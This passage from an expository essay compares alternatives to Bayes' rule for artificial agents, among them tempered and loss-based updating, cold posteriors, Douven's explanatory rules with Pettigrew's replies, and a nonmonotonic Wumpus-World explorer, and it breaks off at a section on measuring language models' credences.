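For example, a program has to estimate the median wait at a clinic and starts with equal credences in 10, 20 and 30 minutes. It observes waits of 12, 19, 22 and 90 minutes. A suitable loss for a median is the distance between θ and x, which adds up to 103 for 10 minutes, 81 for 20 and 97 for 30. With w = 0.1, the program's credences become 8%, 76% and 15%. If the last wait had been mistyped as 9,000 minutes, the credences would be the same, since all three losses would rise by the same amount. A Bayesian who assumed bell-shaped noise would compare squared distances instead and would favor 30 because of the single wait of 90 minutes.

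Bissiri and colleagues argue that this is a proper way to update beliefs, not an approximation to something better. They require that an agent reach the same credences whether it takes in two observations together or one after the other. They also assume that it balances the expected loss on the data against the distance of its new credences from its prior. From these they derive the exponential form above. In one application, they updated beliefs about how 15,608 genetic markers affected the survival of 918 colon cancer patients, without having to model how the patients' underlying risk of death changed over time.

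The weakness is the choice of w. In the clinic example, doubling w to 0.2 raises the credence in 20 minutes from 76% to 95% on the same evidence. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w, such as matching the resulting ranges to standard confidence intervals, but recommend none in particular. Grünwald and van Ommen report that a method related to one of these did very badly in their regression.

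With loss-based updating, an agent also needs a different posterior for each kind of question, whereas it can use a standard posterior for any decision. For example, the clinic can't work out the mean waiting time from credences about the median, and it would need the mean to calculate the total time its patients spend waiting. Loss-based updating therefore suits an agent with one fixed job better than one whose questions vary.

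### When different assumptions fail

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, study what to do when an agent lacks a good prior, a true model or unlimited computing power. If it has all three, they accept that the Bayesian posterior is the only one worth having. Their alternative starts from the fact that Bayes' rule is the solution to an optimization problem. In *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, they write a more general problem as

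choose the q in Π that minimizes (expected total loss under q) + D(q, prior),

where q is a possible set of new credences, Π (capital pi) is the collection of sets the agent may choose from, and D measures distance from the prior. Bayes' rule results if the loss is −log of the likelihood, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and Π leaves out nothing. The designer can change each part separately:

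| What the agent lacks | Part to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A true model | The loss | A loss that limits the influence of extreme observations |
| A good prior | The distance D | A different divergence, so that a poor prior distorts the agent's uncertainty less |
| Unlimited computation | The collection Π | Only credences that treat the unknowns as independent |

The last change can save a lot of memory. An agent that treats 30 yes-or-no questions as independent has to store 30 numbers instead of more than a billion.

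The framework conflicts with Bissiri and colleagues' argument that only the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be used to measure distance from the prior. An agent that uses another divergence may reach different beliefs depending on whether its evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Knoblauch and colleagues would answer that the agent never had the kind of prior that Bissiri and colleagues assume. They found that their rules improved predictions in neural networks and another type of large model. But a designer still has to work out which assumption has failed and how badly.

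In a Bayesian neural network, the hypotheses are possible settings of the network's weights. Nobody has real opinions about these weights, so designers usually choose a standard bell-shaped prior for convenience. Researchers have found that such networks sometimes predict better with a "cold" posterior, which is the usual posterior raised to a power above 1. This makes the agent more confident than Bayes' rule allows, whereas SafeBayes makes it less confident. In the urn game, a power of 2 gives a credence of 0.8 after a black ball, the same overreaction that exposed an agent to a sure loss.

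*Priors Matter* (2025) tested five settings on learners playing simplified Atari games, with 50 runs of each, and found that colder posteriors were clearly associated with better play. The cause is still in dispute. According to *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the effect casts doubt on both the priors and the calculation methods that researchers use. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows how the calculation alone could be responsible. Programs often save computation by treating a network's weights as independent, which can make their predictions too uncertain. In the Gaussian case that the paper analyzes, a suitable cold setting restores the exact Bayesian predictions.

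The best exponent can therefore be below 1 when the model is wrong about noise and above 1 when the prior is poor or the calculation is crude. A general rule to update cautiously would be bad advice for these networks. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with SafeBayes could not have shown this, because they included no exponent above 1.

### Enlarging the model instead

A committed Bayesian can blame these failures on the models and say that if the truth is missing, the agent should add more hypotheses and keep the rule. This reply is clearly right in the two-hypothesis coin examples, because an agent that allowed every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8 would learn the true value with very little extra work. In the regression, a designer who plotted the data would notice the noiseless points and could let the noise level vary with x.

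The reply is weaker when nobody knows what is missing. Grünwald and van Ommen made the Bayesian's results worse by adding hypotheses with more inputs, because the larger model still made the same assumption about noise. A general safeguard against hypercompression is to include every blend of the existing hypotheses as a hypothesis of its own. For regression, this means allowing noise that combines any number of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "clearly not practical". Describing one polynomial of degree 50 and its noise level takes 52 numbers, and describing a blend of ten takes 529. The agent would also lose the exact formulas that make the simpler model quick to update.

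Some Bayesians say that a model only has to express the agent's beliefs, not match the world. Knoblauch and colleagues answer that nobody has time to write down such beliefs exactly, so even on this view the model will be an approximation.

Grünwald and van Ommen think the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to understand the data should treat a low η from SafeBayes as a warning and revise the model. A spam filter that treats the words in a message as independent is wrong about language, but it may still contain a good rule for spotting spam. In that case, it is enough for the updating to find that rule.

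The choice also depends on who can revise the model. A designer with time to inspect the data can often find a better model, and should then keep η at 1. An agent that must work alone for years, such as Griffiths's space probe, can test 25 values of η on its own past predictions, but it has no comparably simple way to think of a kind of noise its designers left out.

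## Simulated doctors who must act before the evidence is complete

Tempered updating helps agents whose hypotheses are all false. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, the philosopher Igor Douven (2020) argues that an agent can have reason to depart from Bayes' rule even when one of its hypotheses is true and it can calculate every posterior exactly. The agent may have to act before it has much evidence, and a rule that gives extra credence to good explanations may lead it to the truth sooner.

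### A bonus for the best explanation

A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and a recent tick bite may suspect Lyme disease because it would explain all three. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Bas van Fraassen sketched a version for credences in 1989, as part of a criticism of the idea, and Douven calls it EXPL. For each hypothesis H, the agent calculates

old credence in H × likelihood of the new evidence under H + bonus for H,

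and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The bonus is a fixed number c for the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, and zero for the others. If several hypotheses tie, they share it. With c = 0, EXPL is Bayes' rule.

In the urn game, urn A is the better explanation of a black ball. Bayes' rule gives urn A a credence of 0.667. With c = 0.05, EXPL gives it (0.375 + 0.05) / (0.5625 + 0.05), or about 0.694.

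Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, notes that the agent has to award the bonus to the hypothesis that best explains its total evidence, because the latest piece alone can favor a different one. Suppose a coin lands heads twice and then tails. The hypothesis that the coin always lands tails best explains the third toss, but the hypothesis that it lands heads about two thirds of the time best explains all three. Under Bayes' rule, the agent gets the same result whether it conditions on the new evidence or on everything it has seen.

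Douven tests two further rules, based on measures of explanatory power by I. J. Good and Karl Popper. Both measures compare the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis with its overall probability. Good's measure is the logarithm of their ratio, and Popper's is their difference divided by their sum. The agent starts from the Bayesian result, then raises its credence in hypotheses that made the evidence more likely than it was overall and lowers it in the rest. A constant c again sets the size of the adjustment. With c = 0.25, a black ball raises the credence in urn A to 0.686 under Popper's rule and 0.705 under Good's.

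### People in the urn game

These rules came from an experiment with the same two urns. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, analyzed Schupbach's interviews with 26 people. In each interview, he picked an urn as in the game and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that he had picked urn A. The correct Bayesian posteriors accounted for 83% of the variation in these estimates, and the posteriors and ratings together accounted for 90%. Douven also reports that participants who gave explanation more weight tended to have more accurate credences.

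Douven and Schupbach then replaced the ratings with values calculated from measures such as Good's and Popper's, and the predictions were still better than those from the posteriors alone. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the urns had equal priors, so both measures can be calculated from the Bayesian posterior. For example, Good's measure for urn A, applied to all the draws so far, is the logarithm of twice the posterior. The better fit could therefore mean only that people's credences depend nonlinearly on the posterior.

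The ratings are more informative, but people may call an urn a good explanation because they already think it likely. Davey, in a review of Douven's 2022 book *The Art of Abduction*, also suggests that people may use explanation as a shortcut when the Bayesian calculation is too hard. In that case the experiment would be evidence of human limits and give no reason to build the same habit into a machine that can do the calculation.

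### Faster on coins, and less accurate

Douven compared EXPL and Bayes' rule on a coin whose chance of heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or any other tenth up to 1. The agents started with equal credence in all eleven values. For each value, he simulated 1,000 runs of 500 tosses, with a bonus of 0.05 for the value closest to the proportion of heads so far. (Read literally, this definition can revive a hypothesis that the tosses have refuted. After one head in 30 tosses, the closest value is 0, which belongs to a coin that never lands heads.)

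EXPL usually reached a credence of 0.9 in the truth sooner than Bayes' rule did. It most often did so at around the 100th toss, whatever the coin, while Bayes' rule mostly took well over 100 tosses. This also held when Douven counted only the point after which the credence stayed above 0.9 for the rest of the run. The difference was significant for every value he tested except 0.1. For a coin that always lands heads, he reports that EXPL takes 14 tosses and Bayes' rule takes 23.

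The bonus often goes to a false hypothesis, especially early on. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gets it only if exactly five were heads, which happens about a quarter of the time. With a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the chance that a false hypothesis gets the whole bonus is still about 17% at the 100th toss, but below 0.01% at the 1,000th.

EXPL accordingly had somewhat worse average Brier scores for most coins. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this does not mean the rules are equally accurate. By the expected-accuracy theorem, Bayes' rule has the better score on average if all eleven values are equally common.

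Douven does not conclude from these results that EXPL is better, because how much accuracy an agent should give up for speed depends on its task. He therefore tested the rules on a specific one.

### Two hundred doctors

A doctor treats patients in a simulated intensive-care unit. One unknown number represents each patient's condition, and it is again a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1. The doctor gets one test result per unit of time. Each test comes back positive with a probability equal to the unknown number, so the tests are mathematically equivalent to flips of a coin with unknown bias. She intervenes as soon as her credence in some value exceeds 0.9. If that hasn't happened after 100 tests, she never intervenes.

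Meanwhile, the patient's risk of death grows at a rate that varies between patients. In one of Douven's examples, the risk at time t is 1 − e^(−t/50), which is 33% at time 20 and 70% at time 60. The right intervention halves the patient's current risk p, and a wrong one raises it to (1 + p)/2.

Douven started with 200 doctors, 50 for each of the four rules. Those who used an explanatory rule each got a random bonus constant between 0 and 0.25. Every doctor treated 100 patients, and her score was the patients' average chance of survival. The higher-scoring half of the doctors, plus an exact copy of each, made up the next generation. Douven repeated this for 100 generations and ran the simulation 100 times.

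No Bayesian was left at the end of any run. The table shows the averages for the doctors in the final generations.

| Rule | Bonus constant c | Patients' chance of survival | Extra deaths per 10,000 patients, compared with EXPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPL | 0.010 | 87.3% | – |
| Popper's rule | 0.227 | 87.2% | 14 |
| Good's rule | 0.117 | 87.1% | 24 |
| Bayes' rule | – | died out | not given |

EXPL was by far the most common rule among the survivors, although its users were the worst doctors at first. Their bonus initially averaged about 0.125, more than ten times the value that turned out best. In some runs, EXPL users died out before selection could remove those with large bonuses. In the others, they usually took over. The winning version of EXPL is much closer to Bayes' rule than the one in the coin simulation. With a bonus of c = 0.01, a black ball in the urn game raises the credence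 in urn A to 0.672, compared with 0.667 for a Bayesian.

When half the doctors drop out in every generation, a small but steady disadvantage is enough to eliminate a group, so we cannot infer from the Bayesians' extinction how many patients they lost.

When Douven used a different family of curves for the risk of death, Popper's rule came first, EXPL second and Good's rule a distant third. The Bayesians died out again. He tried many other variations and was surprised to find none in which the Bayesians won. He is arguing against the claim that Bayes' rule is the only rational rule in every situation, which one counterexample would refute. He does not conclude that everyone should use EXPL.

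### Douven on sure losses and accuracy

EXPL violates Bayes' rule, so a bookmaker could exploit an agent that plans to use it. Douven argues that a non-Bayesian rule may bring benefits that outweigh the risk of a sure loss, just as a restaurant meal may be worth the money even though diners can foresee the bill and could avoid it by cooking at home. He complains that Bayesians have hardly looked for such benefits. He adds that the loss depends on how the agent decides as well as on how it updates, so an agent that looks ahead could refuse the bet that completes the loss.

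Douven objects to the accuracy argument on the grounds that the Brier score is one of many measures, and that choosing between them depends on practical concerns. The argument therefore cannot give a purely epistemic reason to prefer Bayes' rule. According to Davey, Douven's book goes further and denies that a measure of accuracy has to be strictly proper. That requirement may make sense for getting other people to report their credences, but Douven sees no reason to impose it when we assess our own.

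He also objects that the theorem covers only the expected accuracy of the next update, which the agent calculates with the credences it is about to give up. An agent might care more about its actual accuracy, or about getting fairly close to the truth within a reasonable time.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew agrees that the risk of a sure loss does not by itself make a rule irrational, since few agents will face that set of bets. He relies instead on a theorem that Peter Brown published in 1976, which applies to any decision. If an agent will receive some evidence and then choose the option with the highest expected utility, no plan for updating has a higher expected utility under the agent's prior than following Bayes' rule.

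The theorem holds because Bayes' rule only rescales the credences in the cases that the evidence leaves open, so the option that looks best after a Bayesian update was already best under the prior for that evidence. Another rule can match this choice but cannot improve on it. Suppose the agent in the urn game draws a black ball and is then offered a ticket that costs 68 cents and pays $1 if the urn is A. With a credence of 0.694, the agent buys the ticket and loses 1.3 cents on average.

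Pettigrew extends the theorem to a series of decisions, provided that the agent can tell from its evidence at each point which decision it faces. These decisions can include which experiment to run next, a choice Douven had raised as a separate worry. A similar theorem covers accuracy over time. Whether an agent cares mostly about its accuracy next week or in ten years, Bayes' rule does best in expectation, according to the agent's prior.

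Another result does not depend on expectations calculated from the prior. If an agent combines a prior with a non-Bayesian rule, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule is more accurate overall in every possible case. These theorems answer the complaint about the next update, but Douven could reject them because they still assume strictly proper measures.

Pettigrew thinks the contrast between expected and actual results is misleading. Someone with a headache takes the pill that minimizes expected pain because she cares about her actual pain and does not know which pill will work best.

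Douven had earlier suggested that an agent could reach the same posteriors as EXPL without violating Bayes' rule by starting from a different prior. Pettigrew replies that this prior would conflict with known chances. He imagines one urn with two violet balls and one green ball, and another with the colors reversed. To imitate EXPL with a bonus of 0.05, an agent that treats the colors alike would have to expect a violet ball 69.7% of the time from the urn that is two-thirds violet. It would then accept bets that lose money on average. Looking ahead wouldn't stop it from taking these bets, because each is still worth taking according to its own credences. Switching priors without new evidence also violates Bayes' rule and exposes the agent to a sure loss.

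Pettigrew doubts that EXPL's speed is worth much either. An agent could follow a rule of keeping its credences fixed for ten draws, then becoming certain that the urn's contents match those draws exactly, and never changing its credences again. If the agent ever reaches the truth, it does so at the tenth draw. The rule is therefore very fast by Douven's measure, but it is terrible because the agent is usually wrong forever. This objection works against the coin simulation but not the doctor simulation, because a wrong intervention lowers a doctor's score.

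In longer coin simulations, Douven found that EXPL was more accurate than Bayes' rule in most runs. But it was only slightly better in those runs and much worse in the others, so Bayes' rule was more accurate on average. Douven thinks an agent could reasonably prefer to be more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to a drug with three equally likely effects, two small improvements and one disaster, which nobody should prescribe even though it helps most patients.

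Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers also simulated groups whose members updated on their own coin tosses and then averaged their credences with those of members who held similar views. For most coins, some version of EXPL ended up more accurate than Bayes' rule. Pettigrew objects that a Bayesian would not learn from other people by averaging. Suppose two agents have urns of the same unknown type and each draws a black ball, so both have credence 2/3 in type A. Averaging leaves them at 2/3, but the two draws together support a credence of 0.8. EXPL's bonus may have done well partly because it made up for the evidence lost in averaging.

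Pettigrew recommends taking the geometric mean of the agents' credences, which is as easy as averaging. This gives the Bayesian answer if the agents share their credences about the draws as well as about the urns. If they share only their credences about the urns, the geometric mean, like the average, stays at 2/3. They should then multiply their odds, since 2 to 1 times 2 to 1 is 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

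A Bayesian can still value good explanations, as Pettigrew points out, by giving them a higher prior or by giving the evidence a higher likelihood under them.

### The 0.9 threshold

In another of Douven's contests, players raise a hand whenever their credence in a hypothesis passes 0.9. Pettigrew considers a simple version in which a correct call wins a point and an incorrect one loses a point. A Bayesian who wants points would raise a hand at any credence above 0.5. If she has to wait for 0.9 and loses, the decision rule is at fault, and she would not have chosen it.

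The Bayesian doctors had the same handicap. For the patient whose risk is 33% at time 20 and 70% at time 60, suppose a doctor's credence in the leading diagnosis is 0.7 at time 20 and 0.9 at time 60. If she intervenes at time 20, the patient's chance of dying is 0.7 × 16.5% + 0.3 × 66.5%, or about 31%. If she waits until time 60, it is about 40%. A doctor who maximized expected survival would compare acting now with waiting, as the driver at the bridge compared a minute's thought with the time it might save. She would act earlier for patients who were getting worse quickly.

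A Bayesian with a lower threshold can act as quickly as an agent using EXPL. In Douven's coin example, EXPL's credence that the coin always lands heads reaches 0.9 after 14 heads in a row, when Bayes' rule gives 0.78. A Bayesian with a threshold of 0.78 would therefore act on the same toss as an EXPL agent with a threshold of 0.9. The two methods are not equivalent in general, because EXPL's past bonuses remain in the agent's credences and may have gone to hypotheses that later evidence counts against.

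If each condition is equally common among the patients, as the doctors assume, no way of turning test results into interventions could save more patients on average than the best Bayesian policy. This policy updates by Bayes' rule after each test and intervenes as soon as waiting no longer gives a higher expected survival. It requires extra computation and some knowledge of how fast the patients' risks grow. A lower fixed threshold requires neither and might provide much of the benefit.

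Douven defends the threshold by citing studies in which physicians treated patients once the probability of disease passed a certain level. He also suggests that treatment might do enough long-term harm to make 0.9 the right level. But the simulation scored doctors only on whether their patients survived. If long-term harm justified waiting for 0.9, the scores should have penalized doctors for intervening too early, and EXPL lets a doctor intervene when the evidence supports a credence below 0.9. EXPL's success in the simulation therefore suggests that 0.9 was too high for those patients.

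Douven thinks an important advantage of explanatory rules is that their bonus can adapt to the environment. A threshold can adapt too, but he kept it fixed. The 50 EXPL doctors started with 50 different bonuses, so selection could pick the best, while the 50 Bayesians were identical. A fairer contest would give the Bayesians different thresholds and let those evolve as well.

Changing the threshold is also simpler for a designer. EXPL takes slightly more computation than Bayes' rule, as Douven acknowledges, and its credences mislead anyone else who uses them. A nurse who sees "0.9" on a monitor can't tell how much of it comes from the tests and how much from the bonus. EXPL makes more sense if somebody else has fixed the threshold, as a hospital's rules might, and the designer can change only the update rule.

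Even then the designer has to find the right bonus. In the first generation of doctors, those who used EXPL with an average bonus of 0.125 did far worse than the Bayesians. Davey observes that Douven says little about how an agent could know in advance which rule suits its situation.

### Explanatory rules in a market model

In *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) avoided the threshold problem by scoring the credences themselves. They used a model of asset prices in which simulated traders choose among four strategies, each described by two numbers, one for how strongly it follows trends and one for its bias. The researchers treated both numbers for one strategy as unknown, which gave them 289 hypotheses with equal priors. They ran the model 10,000 times under each hypothesis to estimate how likely different averages and variations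 in price were.

Their rules reward every hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence. They did not use EXPL, because nobody knows the right bonus for such a problem and many hypotheses explained the data almost equally well. They compared their rules with Bayes' rule in 20 scenarios, made up of two versions of the market, five true hypotheses for each, and two measures of success: how close the credences came to the truth, and how close the resulting forecasts came to those of the true hypothesis. The best rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its Bayesian posterior, won in 15 scenarios, while Bayes' rule won in three.

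With equal priors, multiplying the likelihood by the posterior amounts to squaring the likelihood. The winning rule is therefore tempered updating with η = 2, which raises the probability to 0.8 after a black ball in the urn game. It updates more strongly than Bayes' rule on the same likelihoods and uses no additional information about explanation.

The choice of evidence probably favored overconfident agents. De Pretis and colleagues always used the outcome that the true hypothesis made most likely, rather than drawing the evidence at random. Real evidence is sometimes misleading, and overconfident agents do worst when it is. If they had drawn both the true hypothesis and the evidence at random, using the model's probabilities, Bayes' rule would have had the best average Brier score.

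Two of the 20 results are also doubtful. De Pretis and colleagues report distances from the truth of about 1.4 for these two, which are possible only if an agent is nearly certain of one false hypothesis. But by their own figures, no hypothesis had a credence above 14%.

De Pretis and colleagues conclude that no rule is best everywhere, and note that the one that won in most scenarios came last in some. For many tasks the choice of rule would not have mattered, because an agent that acted on its leading hypothesis would have done the same thing under any of them. In all ten combinations of market and true hypothesis, every rule gave the highest credence to the same hypothesis, which was the true one in only two.

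## A simulated cave explorer that can withhold belief

Douven's doctors had a credence in every condition a patient might have, whichever rule they used. A program can also have no belief about a question. Dantas compared such a program with one that follows Bayes' rule, in a simulated cave where looking for evidence can kill the explorer.

### The cave

The simulation is a version of the Wumpus World, a standard exercise in artificial intelligence. The cave is a square grid of rooms. One room holds a monster called the Wumpus, another holds a heap of gold, and some of the rest have bottomless pits. The explorer dies if it enters a room with a pit or the Wumpus. It cannot see these dangers from a neighboring room, but every room beside a pit has a breeze, and every room beside the Wumpus has a stench. The explorer starts in a safe corner and tries to leave with the gold.

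Dantas added false signs, so a room can have a breeze or a stench for no reason. Because these signs are permanent, checking the room again does not expose them. He also gave the explorer a second goal, to form accurate beliefs about as many rooms as possible. In a cave of 6 × 6 rooms, the explorer faces 72 questions, two for each room, about whether it has a pit and whether it has the Wumpus.

The Bayesian explorer knows how common pits and false signs are. If 10% of rooms have pits, it starts with credence 0.1 in a pit in every room except the entrance. It also divides its credence about the Wumpus's location equally among those rooms, so each gets 1/35 in a 6 × 6 cave.

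### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

The other explorer uses nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new premises can cancel a conclusion, unlike in ordinary deductive logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A program can do the same with the rule "birds fly unless something is abnormal" by assuming that nothing is abnormal until it has reason to conclude otherwise.

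The explorer has two rules about pits:

- If a room has a breeze and nothing is abnormal, all the neighboring rooms have pits.
- If a room has no breeze, none of the neighboring rooms has a pit.

The rule about rooms without a breeze has no exceptions and overrides the other rule. The explorer's beliefs are all-or-nothing, and it has no belief about a room until a rule supplies one.

Suppose there is no breeze at the entrance, so the two rooms next to it, A and B, have no pits. The explorer goes to A and feels a breeze. A's other neighbors are C and D, and the explorer concludes that both have pits. C is also next to B, so when the explorer visits B and feels no breeze, it concludes instead that C has no pit. It still believes that D has a pit. The table compares this belief with the Bayesian's credence when 10% of rooms have pits.

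| Latest evidence | Nonmonotonic explorer on D | Bayesian credence in a pit in D, with 1% false breezes | The same, with 30% false breezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breeze at the entrance | no belief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breeze in A | pit | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| No breeze in B | pit | 0.92 | 0.27 |

The nonmonotonic explorer starts with no belief about whether C has a pit, becomes certain that it does, and then becomes certain that it does not. Bayes' rule allows neither change, because conditionalizing cannot create a credence where there was none or lower a credence of 1.

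The explorer keeps a tally for each room to find the Wumpus. Each stench adds a point to the neighboring rooms and takes a point from all the others. The explorer eliminates the neighbors of any room without a stench. If one room leads, it believes that the Wumpus is there. If several rooms tie for the lead, it withholds belief about them and rules out the rest.

Having no belief is different from having a credence of 1/2. Dantas, in *Epistemic Sanity or why you shouldn't be opinionated or skeptical*, cites an argument for this by the philosopher Jane Friedman. If an agent assigns each of ten rooms a credence of 1/2 of having a pit, and treats the rooms as independent, it must be almost certain that at least one has no pit. But an agent that has suspended judgment about each room should be able to suspend judgment about whether all ten have pits.

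### Scoring an agent with no opinion

The accuracy argument for Bayes' rule compares agents that have credences in the same statements, so it does not settle whether an agent should have a credence at all. The Brier score cannot settle this either, because it adds up penalties and so gives an agent with no beliefs a perfect score of 0. Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* examines two alternatives. If we add up rewards for closeness to the truth, having no attitude scores the same as being certain of a falsehood. If we average the penalties, a missing attitude affects the score exactly as an attitude with the average accuracy of the agent's other attitudes would.

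Dantas instead measures the amounts of truth, t, and falsehood, f, in an agent's beliefs. In the simplest version, a credence of 0.8 in a true statement adds 0.8 to t and 0.2 to f. A missing belief adds nothing to either. He combines the two amounts in two ways:

α = (t − f) / (t + f + c)

β = (t − f) / n

Here c is a small constant, 0.01, and n is the number of questions. The denominator of α depends on how much the agent believes, while that of β depends on how many questions it could have beliefs about.

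For example, suppose an explorer has ten beliefs, all true. It also knows that the Wumpus is in one of three other rooms but has no evidence about which, so there are 13 questions in all.

| Attitude to the three rooms | t | f | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | 10 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| Credence 1/3 in each | 11.67 | 1.33 | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| Certain of the right room | 13 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
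| Certain of a wrong room | 11 | 2 | 0.692 | 0.692 |

When the explorer spreads its credence over the three rooms, it adds slightly more truth than falsehood, so β rises. α falls because the new credences are much less accurate than its ten existing beliefs. Dantas states that withholding belief gives the higher α in such a case whenever t is greater than f. That holds only if α is already above about 0.11, but the explorers normally score far higher.

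### Results in three conditions

Dantas simulated up to 50,000 random caves for each setting. The practical score was 1,000 for escaping with the gold and −1,000 for dying. He also multiplied α and β by 1,000. The table shows average scores at the end of the range he tested in each condition, using the simplest version of α and β.

| Cave | Score | Bayesian | Nonmonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence: 10% pits, 1% false signs, 10 × 10 rooms | α | 853 | 857 |
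| | β | 852 | 495 |
| | practical | about 360 | about 360 |
| Misleading signs: 10% pits, 50% false signs, 6 × 6 rooms | α | 775 | 527 |
| | β | 775 | 86 |
| | practical | about 22 | about 22 |
| Many pits: 100% pits, 1% false signs, 6 × 6 rooms | α | 918 | 978 |
| | β | 918 | 80 |
| | practical | 0 | 0 |

When the evidence was good, the nonmonotonic explorer did as well in practice as the Bayesian one, although it had beliefs about only a little over half of the questions. The two were also level on α, but this depends on how one measures error. The Bayesian explorer's α was 917 with squared errors, as in the Brier score, and 926 with logarithmic errors, while the nonmonotonic explorer's stayed at 857.

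False signs hurt the nonmonotonic explorer more than the Bayesian one because it cannot discount a breeze. When 30% of rooms had false signs, the Bayesian's practical score was 94 and the nonmonotonic explorer's was 78. At 50%, the signs were so unreliable that both had almost nothing to gain from the cave.

When more than about 35% of rooms had pits, exploring was so dangerous that both explorers learned little. In these caves, the nonmonotonic explorer had a higher α than the Bayesian, whichever way Dantas measured error. The Bayesian still had the higher β.

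### Neither measure is a good guide

Little of the Bayesian's β in dangerous caves comes from evidence. When half the rooms had pits, its average was 479. It would have scored 460 before its first observation, mostly because it began with a credence of 1/35 that the Wumpus was in any given room, which is nearly right for the 34 rooms without it. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot objects to totals of this kind because a vast number of barely accurate credences about whether a particle is at some arbitrary place would outscore certainty about everything humanity will ever learn.

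α has the opposite fault. The nonmonotonic explorer starts with two true beliefs, that the entrance has no pit and no Wumpus, and these alone give it an α of 995. That is higher than any average in the table, so an explorer that cared only about α would have little reason to take a step. In the example with three rooms, finding the Wumpus would have raised α by only 0.0002.

The caves with the most pits show how misleading α can be. The nonmonotonic explorer's β of 80 means that its true beliefs outnumbered its false ones by about 6, out of 72 questions. The Bayesian's true beliefs outnumbered its false ones by about 66. Its confidence was well founded, since it knew that nearly every room had a pit. The nonmonotonic explorer's rules didn't use this information, yet it scores higher on α. Knowing how common pits are is itself evidence, although Dantas describes these caves as ones where evidence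 is out of reach.

Talbot also objects to averages because they rank an agent that is certain of one truth and has no other beliefs above one that is almost certain of every contingent truth. The constant c in α reduces this problem only a little, since a single true belief still scores 0.990, while 990 true beliefs and 10 false ones score 0.980.

Dantas prefers α for three reasons. First, the Bayesian's extra beliefs in dangerous caves brought no practical benefit. Second, finite agents have to limit how much they take in, because new information can make old memories harder to retrieve, and α fits this limit by giving smaller and smaller rewards for additional truths. Third, avoiding falsehood should take priority over believing truths. Under β, an agent that believes both a statement and its negation scores as well as one that believes neither, while α normally penalizes the contradiction.

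Dantas also mentions penalizing contradictions by scoring beliefs as R × t − W × f, with W greater than R. This seems more useful to a designer than α, because the weights can reflect the task. An agent with all-or-nothing beliefs then expects a better score from believing a statement than from withholding belief if the statement's probability is above W / (R + W). If a false belief does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.75. A program that marks rooms for a rescue team to enter might need a much higher threshold.

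### Actions and computing time

Equal practical scores do not show that the explorers' beliefs were equally useful, because the two also choose actions differently. The Bayesian values entering a room at

1,000 × (credence in gold − credence in a pit − credence in the Wumpus).

The nonmonotonic explorer values a room at −1,000 if it believes the room contains a pit or the Wumpus, and typically at 500 if it has no belief about what is there. It values leaving the cave at 0.

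Suppose the Wumpus must be in one of two rooms, neither of which has a pit. The Bayesian explorer values entering either room at about −500, plus a little for the chance of gold, so it would rather leave. The nonmonotonic explorer withholds belief about both rooms. This protects its α, but it also makes the explorer value each room at 500, so it would rather enter one than leave, despite an even chance of death.

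The Bayesian's formula also includes only the danger and the gold in the next room, not what the explorer might learn there or reach from there. With a 5% risk of death and a 3% chance of gold, it gives a value of −20, even if the gold is very probably in the rooms beyond. A Bayesian that planned further ahead might have made better use of its credences. To compare the beliefs alone, Dantas would have had to give both explorers equally good ways of acting on them.

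The difference in computing time is clearer. Dantas counted how often each program changed a variable while updating. The count grew at most polynomially with the cave's size for the nonmonotonic explorer, but exponentially for the Bayesian one. The cave's network is too interconnected for the fast exact methods because neighboring pits can cause the same breezes. A more efficient Bayesian program could skip rooms that are not next to any visited room, since its credences about pits there have not changed. This would reduce the work but not remove the underlying difficulty.

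None of the scores includes a penalty for computation. With one, the nonmonotonic explorer would score higher than the Bayesian in caves with good evidence, where it did as well in practice with less work. This is a better argument for its rules than its high α in dangerous caves, and by the standard of bounded optimality, those rules could be the right choice for a slow machine in a large cave. When 30% of signs were false, the Bayesian scored 16 points more, and a designer would have to decide whether that justified its longer calculations.

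The dangerous caves provide little evidence about updating, because the explorers made so few observations there. Dantas accepts that this result is more direct evidence against requiring a credence in every statement than against Bayes' rule. He did not test a program that calculates credences by Bayes' rule and forms a belief only when a credence is high enough. Such a program could discount unreliable breezes and still leave questions open, although it would need as much computing time as the Bayesian explorer.

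## Language models revising their beliefs on new evidence

Dantas could look up what his cave explorers believed because he had programmed a place to store each belief. But developers train a language model to predict text, and what it learns is spread over billions of numbers, none of which is its credence that it will rain tomorrow. To test whether a model follows Bayes' rule, researchers first have to choose a way to measure its credences, and their choice affects the answer.

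### How to read a model's credence

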